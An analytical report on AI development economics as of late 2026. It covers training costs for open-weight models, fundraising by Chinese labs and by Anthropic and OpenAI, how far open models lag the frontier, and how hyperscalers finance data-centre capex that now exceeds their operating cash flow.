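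Fine-tuning DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters, on 100 million tokens (about 75 million words) takes 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 15 H100 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At October 2026 rental prices, that comes to $42. The real cost would be several times higher, because V3 is too big for one chip and spreading it over many leaves them idle some of the time. It would still be much less than the pay of whoever prepares the training examples.

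Running the largest open models is harder. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Even eight of the older B200 chips cost about $470,000 a year to rent at September prices. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index of ability. Most small users therefore pay a hosting company, which shares the chips among many customers.

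For the second aim, the $73 copy of GPT-2 is the cheapest documented case, but GPT-2 is very weak by current standards. DeepSeek's V3 is a more useful benchmark. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI hardware, gave it a combined score of 94.1 on a set of tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. V3's final training run cost $5.58 million in late 2024. If the computing needed has fallen 3-fold to 6-fold a year since then, training an equally capable model at the end of 2026 would cost between $0.2 million and $0.85 million at October's chip rental prices. These figures are projected from a trend, and few developers have a reason to test them because they can download V3 for free.

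### What DeepSeek's $5.58 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The run took about 57 days and used 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 each (Live in the Future, *DeepSeek Trained a Frontier Model for $6 Million*, 2026).

The number of chip-hours is believable. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule above takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 2.79 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at about a third of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is unremarkable.

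However, the price covers only the official training run. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The price also assumes rented chips, but DeepSeek did not just rent chips for two months, as a start-up might. Buying 2,048 of them at $40,000 each would cost about $82 million.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek gave an even smaller figure for R1, the reasoning model that made it famous that January. It put the computing cost at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 per chip-hour. This paid for the extra training, mostly reinforcement learning, that turned V3's base model into R1. The figure is a good guide to the cost of an ambitious adaptation if someone has already paid for the base model.

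Estimates of DeepSeek's other spending are much rougher. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's chips cost $1.3 billion, or $325 million a year if spread evenly over four years. Live in the Future notes that this estimate was inferred from a reported stock of 50,000 chips, not disclosed by DeepSeek. If V3's final run took 12.3 per cent of research computing, as final runs did at the Chinese developer Z.ai, the research behind V3 would have cost about $45 million. The annual chip figure and the research figure measure different things, since the chips also served customers and trained other models, but both are many times the reported cost of V3's final run.

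DeepSeek's staff cost less than they would have in California. AI engineers in China earn about $57,000 a year on average, according to Fortune (2026), so 200 of them would cost about $11 million a year, twice the cost of the V3 training run. DeepSeek probably pays its best researchers far more than the average, because it has been losing people to rivals with more money.

DeepSeek showed that the final training run for a near-frontier model could be very cheap, but it was never a developer with modest funds. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company largely through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it could own a large stock of chips without raising money from outside investors.

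### Why DeepSeek then raised $23 billion

That arrangement lasted until 2026. As late as April, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking to raise at least $300 million. In May, Liang warned potential investors that the company could lose momentum if it lacked the money to keep its best people and expand its computing. In June, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, The Decoder reported.

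Liang put up about 20 billion yuan of that himself, so outsiders supplied roughly 60 per cent. The internet company Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* (2026). The terms were unusually favourable to Liang. Investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, accept a five-year ban on selling and give up voting rights. Only China's state AI fund invested directly and kept its votes.

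Within weeks, DeepSeek began seeking a second round of up to 50 billion yuan. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reported that the company had raised about twice that by October. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) later put the total at 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). Nearly 30 investors took part, including the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. Together, the two rounds raised about $23 billion, more than 4,000 times the cost of V3's final training run.

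The size of DeepSeek's two rounds makes sense only if the money is meant to pay for expansion. AI Central's *The Dark Horse Goes Public* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the two rounds would cover its losses for more than a century. DeepSeek has said it will double its staff, including in data centres and AI agents, and it is reportedly designing its own inference chip. At Epoch AI's American prices, $23 billion would build and equip about 0.6 gigawatts of data centre.

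DeepSeek plans to raise more money. In September it hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and it aims to start the process before the end of the year. One purpose is to give researchers shares that they can eventually sell, according to Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026). A more efficient training method doesn't make it easier to keep researchers, and it may make it harder, because rivals will pay a great deal for people who know how the method works.

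### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Moonshot is probably the best recent example of a small team getting close to the frontier. It had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, which early testers placed level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. Moonshot has relied on large investments as well as thrift. By September 2026 it had raised more than $5.5 billion, including over $2 billion in May, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026). The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reported that the company was also considering a listing there in early 2027 to raise up to $5 billion.

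Moonshot still needed money after training K3. Demand for the model strained its computing capacity, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that a small lab with good judgement can reduce the computing needed to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one". K3 also isn't especially cheap to run, at an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

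Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so estimates of their costs can draw on published accounts. According to Epoch AI's reading of the prospectuses, Zhipu spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, less than a sixth of what Anthropic spent. *The Problem of AI Profitability in the U.S. and China*, published in The Politic, notes that Zhipu still made a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) in those six months. That is cheap for a developer following the leading labs, but far more than a typical start-up can afford to lose.

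Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, found that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) through private rounds and listings, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). That is about 20 times as much, not counting DeepSeek's October round. These companies train models efficiently, but they began raising large amounts of outside capital in the same year that their models came close to the leaders'.

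Some of this reflects investors' enthusiasm, and companies often raise more than they need when money is on offer. But low revenue also leaves them with few other sources. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. 张 (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the annualised figures:

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
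|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $65 billion |
| OpenAI | About $40 billion |
| ByteDance | About $4 billion |
| Alibaba | About $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | About $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion |
| MiniMax | About $0.8 billion |

The revenue figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models and leave out what AI adds to their other businesses. DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain. Rhodium put it at only $500 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

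Open weights help a follower win users but make it hard to charge them. When Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, it offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models and hosts. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to the same model, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Similarly, only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

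A follower can therefore spend much less than a leader but depend more on investors. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, whereas Moonshot had raised more than five times its annualised revenue.

Followers that belong to a profitable company can avoid this problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, best known for delivering food, announced it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made chips. Meituan could pay for the training from its other business, but a company of that size does not have modest funds.

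### How far behind are the followers?

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, measured the lag for each open-weight model by counting the days between its release and that of the earliest closed model that had scored at least as well on a fixed version of the same index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). No open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

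Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, so wealth doesn't guarantee a smaller lag.

Other researchers used different tests. Epoch AI (2026) used its own combined index of ability, and *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, ranked models on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also tested cybersecurity. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

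| What the researchers measured | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, from Tom's Hardware |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
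| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far the followers lag. A developer can train on material that resembles a public test, which raises the score more than it helps with real work. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks for much the same reason, and guessed that it was six months behind overall at release.

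Three months is therefore probably the low end, and about six is a safer figure for general use. All these comparisons also start from the date a leader released its model. Leaders have usually had the model for some time before then, so followers are further behind the best existing models than these figures indicate.

### How followers save money

The cheapest help comes from published methods. V3's technical report describes a design that works at large scale, so another developer can adopt it without paying to test the alternatives. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, whose design closely resembles V3's. Final training runs take only about a tenth of research computing at a company such as OpenAI, so a follower that could skip half of the rest would cut its research computing bill by 45 per cent. However, OpenAI and Anthropic now publish little about how they train their best models, so followers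 learn many of their methods from one another.

Open weights let a developer skip pretraining, usually the most expensive single step. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The fine-tuned models were much better at reasoning than the originals.

That is also an example of distillation, since the small models were trained on R1's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may need many attempts at a hard problem before it succeeds, and it may get only one reward per attempt. In distillation, it is trained on complete worked solutions from the start. If the stronger model's weights are open, the developer can also see the probability it assigned to every possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone.

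Buying a leading model's answers to train another model costs little compared with the research that made those answers possible. A billion tokens of output from Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 cost $10,000. But leading developers commonly forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, and can close the accounts of those who do.

Observers disagree about how much of the performance of Moonshot's K3 comes from distillation. US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models and of using restricted Nvidia chips, and Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. thezvi believed that distillation from Claude explained some of K3's performance but nowhere near all of it. He judged K3 closer to the frontier in its later training than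 in its pretraining, as one would expect if Claude's answers had helped, since such answers are a poor substitute for pretraining. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, and training a model that large takes a lot of computing however good the methods are.

None of these savings helps a developer that wants to lead the frontier, and they could shrink if leaders guard their models more closely or other followers stop releasing weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment.

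### New laboratories in the West

Several of the best-known researchers to start AI companies have raised large sums, which suggests that cheaper training has not removed the need for them. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion the following spring, with no product to sell. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, about three months before it launched its first product.

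These rounds are imperfect evidence of how much money a competitive model requires. Investors were competing to back famous founders, who had good reason to accept money on good terms. Much of the money also goes on pay, because a new laboratory has to outbid companies that can offer researchers millions of dollars. But the founders still chose to raise billions, even though they knew more than almost anyone about how OpenAI trained its models and so were unusually well placed to avoid failed experiments.

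Thinking Machines has since worked on the cheaper aims as well. Its first product was a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, and in July 2026 it released its own open-weight model, Inkling, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. A smaller version runs on a single Nvidia B300, so customers can build on the company's work for a tiny fraction of what it raised.

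### What still takes a large raise

Developers with modest funds can now adapt an open model or reproduce what the best models could do two years ago. A university department or a small company can pay for the computing out of its ordinary budget, and its main costs will be staff and data.

The figures in earlier sections can be used to estimate the cost of matching a leading model six months later. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, cost $190 million at October's rental prices. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a developer that matches the result six months later needs about $78 million for its final run. If that run takes 12.3 per cent of its research computing, as at Zhipu, the whole effort costs about $630 million. Copying published methods and distilling existing models could reduce this considerably, perhaps to $200 million or $300 million, but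 the developer would have to repeat the effort for the next model and would also need chips to serve its customers.

A rich owner or a profitable parent company can cover that, as High-Flyer did for DeepSeek. An independent company generally has to raise the money, and in 2026 the leading Chinese followers raised billions.

Leading the field costs even more. Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion worth of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies had been able to spend billions on developing a model. It describes three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, as spending without success, which left OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead.

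## How far can the largest technology companies pay from their own cash?

An AI developer owned by a larger company can do without outside investors as long as the parent's other businesses bring in more cash than the parent spends. Google and Meta had such a surplus for years and used much of it to buy back their own shares. Their AI researchers had to persuade the parent's managers, rather than lenders or venture funds, to pay for computing.

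When capex overtakes operating cash flow, the parent company can stop buying back shares and draw on its savings. After that, it has to spend less or raise outside capital. Capex can exceed operating cash flow even when profits are large. According to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation in calculating that profit, but paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment in the same three months.

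### Epoch AI's forecast

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated when this would happen to the five hyperscalers as a group. It added up the operating cash flow and capex in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and fitted a constant growth rate to each total from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow about 23 per cent.

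At those rates, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, each year. If s is the share of operating cash flow that a company currently spends on capex, then

years until capex overtakes cash flow = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(1.38)

A company that spends half of its cash flow on capex has a little over two years before capex exceeds cash flow, and one that spends 85 per cent has six months. Epoch AI found that the five companies' combined capex would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

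The date depends on the method. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moves the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters. Adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects a lot of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch AI counted only cash payments, so it left out new finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in instalments. It also extended past trends without estimating how much cash the new data centres would earn.

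### Did the lines cross?

They crossed on schedule. The table compares Epoch AI's dates with the third-quarter results, which come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | When Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had | Not included in 王's figures |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
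| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The four companies with available figures had a combined free cash flow of minus $26 billion. Oracle would have needed a surplus of that size to offset the deficit, but its free cash flow was negative in the year to May. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) also found that the five biggest spenders could no longer cover their spending with cash from their operations.

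Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative well before Epoch AI's dates. Alphabet's did so in the second quarter. Meta's was negative for the first time since the company listed in 2012, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). Capex had sped up. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

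Part of Alphabet's shortfall was a matter of timing. Bills, taxes, inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of its cash, and it paid a $5.2 billion European fine. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, its cash flow would have covered its capex. But some of that outflow was also spending on AI. Alphabet now sells its TPU chips to other companies, and the money it spends on chips for sale counts as inventory, not capex. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

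Full-year figures remove seasonal swings. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September, so its shortfall is not just a weak quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow over the same period was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

Microsoft obtains a lot of equipment through finance leases, so its surplus looks larger than it would if capex included them. With those leases included, its capex in the last quarter of 2025 was $37.5 billion, more than its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

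The new data centres are earning money, but spending has grown faster. Operating income at Amazon's cloud business rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, and at Google's it tripled to $11.1 billion. Amazon's annual operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, while its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, or $2.52 for each extra dollar of cash flow. The Next Web reported that Reuters had calculated the same ratio for all five hyperscalers between 2025 and 2027, and that their spending was expected to rise by $1.57 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

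Cash flow should catch up with capex if capex growth slows, but analysts don't expect that soon. Analysts surveyed for Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) expected Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. S&P Global expects the combined free cash flow of the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

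### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Published capex totals cover different companies and different kinds of spending. Fitzgerald adds up the companies' own spending plans. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, gives one figure for cash payments and a larger one that includes finance leases and customers' advance payments. The investment firm Vanguard compiles analysts' forecasts, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a forecast by Bank of America.

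| Period | Capex | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Fitzgerald |
| Fiscal 2026 | Over $690 billion | The same four and Oracle, cash payments only | FactSet |
| 2026 | Close to $800 billion | The same five, with finance leases and advance payments | FactSet |
| 2026 | $777 billion | "Hyperscalers", without names | Vanguard |
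| 2027 | About $1.1 trillion | "Hyperscalers", without names | Vanguard |
| 2027 | Up to $1.16 trillion | "Hyperscalers", without names | Bank of America, from LaC News24 |

Fitzgerald's total is the most recent for 2026. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of it, Alphabet for $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135 billion to $145 billion. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouse robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

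Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on whether they include SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion that year, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The 2027 figure is about a quarter of Bank of America's total.

Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to have a $163 billion cash shortfall in 2027. If that shortfall is capex minus operating cash flow, their operating cash flow would still cover about 86 per cent of their capex.

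### What fills the gap

In the third quarter of 2026, operating cash flow covered about 72 per cent of capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The companies drew the other $45 billion from savings, lenders and shareholders.

Bonds have supplied most of the outside money. The five hyperscalers issued $17 billion of them in 2024, $108 billion in 2025 and $159 billion in roughly the first five months of 2026, Hindustan Times reported. By the end of September, the total for 2026 had reached $218 billion, according to LaC News24.

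They have also borrowed in many currencies, which lets them reach investors who don't buy dollar bonds. Alphabet has issued bonds in US and Canadian dollars, yen, euros, Swiss francs and pounds, including a 100-year sterling bond.

FactSet calculates that new debt rose from 9 per cent of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32 per cent in the year to mid-2026, and that they now owe about $700 billion in total. Each company except Oracle still owes no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. These four could therefore borrow much more without losing their high credit ratings.

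Even so, in June 2026 Alphabet priced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company. Of this, $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI capital expenditure. The other $40 billion is a programme of gradual sales, mainly to cover taxes due when employees receive shares. Alphabet used to pay those taxes from its cash, so the programme also frees money for data centres.

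Under the pecking-order theory, a company with so much room to borrow should not sell shares. According to FactSet, Alphabet did so to protect its credit rating and to raise money before Anthropic and OpenAI sought funding from the same investors. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, far more than the $9.1 billion it immediately needed to cover its shortfall, and bought back no shares.

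Meta followed in October with a $25 billion share sale. Finance.ua puts Meta's wider plan at $95 billion of securities, with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which have an interest in Meta being able to keep buying chips.

A hyperscaler that rents a site under an ordinary lease reports no capex for it. Instead, the rent lowers its operating cash flow over many years. The site's owner still has to raise the money to build it, usually from private credit funds.

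FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion of lease commitments, more than their total borrowing, that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets.

### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft has relied least on bonds. After paying for its capex in the third quarter of 2026, it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, and had about $8 billion left over. Late deliveries from suppliers kept its capex at $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion, but Microsoft would have had a surplus even if it had spent the full amount in cash. It expects positive free cash flow for the year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*.

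The day after publishing those results, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US issue since 2017. Investors placed orders for $115 billion (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia, *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*). Microsoft, which has the top credit rating, pays 1.05 percentage points more than the US government on its 40-year bonds, compared with about 1.33 for Alphabet. One fund manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft eyes to raise at least $25 billion in first US bond* (2026) saw no real need for the sale and called its timing opportunistic.

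Microsoft had been using leases to finance itself for some time before that. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, called leasing "a form of financing" that the company had been using, in Eastern Eye's *Microsoft raises £19bn in bonds to fund AI expansion* (2026). Microsoft's small bond debt therefore understates how much it depends on outside capital.

Oracle has borrowed the most relative to its cash flow. In the year to May 2026, its capex was 174 per cent of its operating cash flow, up from 47 per cent four years earlier, so its own operations paid for only 57 per cent of what it built. Much of that was capacity for OpenAI. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year. It has also signed leases of 15 to 19 years, totalling almost three times its planned capex for the following year.

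In July, S&P Global lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above speculative grade, citing rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. In October, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Smith and colleagues reported that Oracle would let its total debt grow by only $10 billion over that period.

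Oracle had planned to raise about $40 billion in one year. To keep its promise, it will have to earn much more, build less, or get customers and landlords to pay for more of the equipment. It expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next.

### How much of the spending serves frontier training?

Epoch AI separately estimated how much computing each of the five best-equipped frontier developers used at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of H100 chips. It found that together they used less than half of the world's AI computing.

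| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates from mid-2025 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Its largest site and an OpenAI memo |
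| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its data centres in Memphis |
| World | About 16 million | Chip sales, assuming three months to install them |

The five developers account for roughly 40 per cent of the world total. The rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and recommendation systems, which are the main way AI has paid for itself at Meta so far. Epoch AI calls the estimates tentative, and the figures for Google and Meta are little more than educated guesses. If chips take six months to install, the world total falls to about 12 million and the developers' share rises.

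The developers don't use all their computing for training either. Suppose they have 45 per cent of the world's AI computing, to allow for some error, and split it as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, with 66 per cent for training, research and internal use. If final training runs take 10 to 23 per cent of that, their share of all AI computing is

0.45 × 0.66 × (0.10 to 0.23) ≈ 3 to 7 per cent

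The next table applies a sixfold gain in efficiency to capex of $730 billion. It assumes that all the capex is for AI, that it is divided the same way as the computing already in use, and that developers train and experiment no more than before. The amounts are therefore rough, and the last assumption makes them too high.

| What becomes six times cheaper | Share of capex saved | Amount |
|---|---|---|
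| Final training runs | 2.5 to 5.7 per cent | $18 billion to $42 billion |
| All research computing at the five developers | 25 per cent | $180 billion |
| The same, if the five had 80 per cent of AI computing | 44 per cent | $320 billion |

Most of the capex would remain in every case. The last row allows for the possible rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's share described earlier.

The effect on the hyperscalers' need for outside capital could be larger, because they only have to raise the capex their own cash doesn't cover. Bank of America puts the hyperscalers' 2027 shortfall at 14 per cent of capex, so a 25 per cent saving on capex would more than cover it. Cheaper final training runs alone would remove between 18 and 41 per cent of the shortfall.

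But the hyperscalers would save this money only if they bought fewer chips, and in 2026 they had other customers for any chips a developer gave up. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said of its new capacity that "customers are gobbling it up", and Microsoft could not meet demand for its cloud services. Meta was reportedly planning to rent out the computing it didn't need.

These companies also couldn't cut spending quickly. Alphabet has signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for items such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about five years of its operating cash flow at the current rate.

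## Why do model developers sell so much equity?

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older, highly profitable business to draw on, as the AI divisions of Google and Meta do, and their financial records are too short to appeal to most bond investors. They have paid for most of their growth by selling shares, or notes that turn into shares.

### How the rounds grew

Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation in early 2025 and $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation that September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation (Fortune, 2026).

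In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's largest funding round, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The three investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, which made the valuation $852 billion including the new money.

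Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on 12 June at $135 a share, valuing it at $1.77 trillion. The sale raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $86.2 billion when the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so only part of that money is for AI.

Anthropic followed in November at $83 a share. The main offering raised $81.3 billion, and the sale of extra shares brought that to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, for a total of $119.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees and about $2 billion paid to the founders for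 their own shares.

| Date | Developer | Amount raised | Valuation | Amount as a share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $86.2 billion | $1.77 trillion | 4.9% |
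| November 2026 | OpenAI (first part of a round) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About 8% |

In each of these sales, investors bought roughly 6 to 8 per cent of Anthropic. The amounts raised grew because the valuation rose about 24-fold in less than two years. A 5.7 per cent stake brought in $3.5 billion in early 2025 and would have brought in about $85 billion at the listing price. The founders also give up little control by selling shares, because they keep 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many ordinary shares the company issues.

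OpenAI has not listed. It had filed confidentially for a listing by June, according to PitchBook (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it was aiming for 2027 but could list earlier if growth stayed strong (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). Brockman later said he thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027. The company set out to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target as AI shares fell. It had received $11 billion by 6 November and expected the round to reach no more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

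### Why sell shares with $132 billion in the bank?

Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The total of $131.7 billion was equal to 93 per cent of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Tully gave a total of $122 billion, which doesn't match the sum of Mint's two figures. At the end of September the total was $131.9 billion, and Anthropic had moved some of the cash into short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

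Anthropic has spent a lot of money, but customers' payments covered most of it. Mowshowitz's conclusion that it "has spent very little money" is therefore wrong. Most of the money from investors was also recent. Anthropic had $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, and its free cash flow in the next six months was about $3.5 billion. So roughly $108 billion, or three-quarters of everything it had raised, must have arrived in the first half of 2026. That includes $65 billion from late May, which it had little time to spend before the June count.

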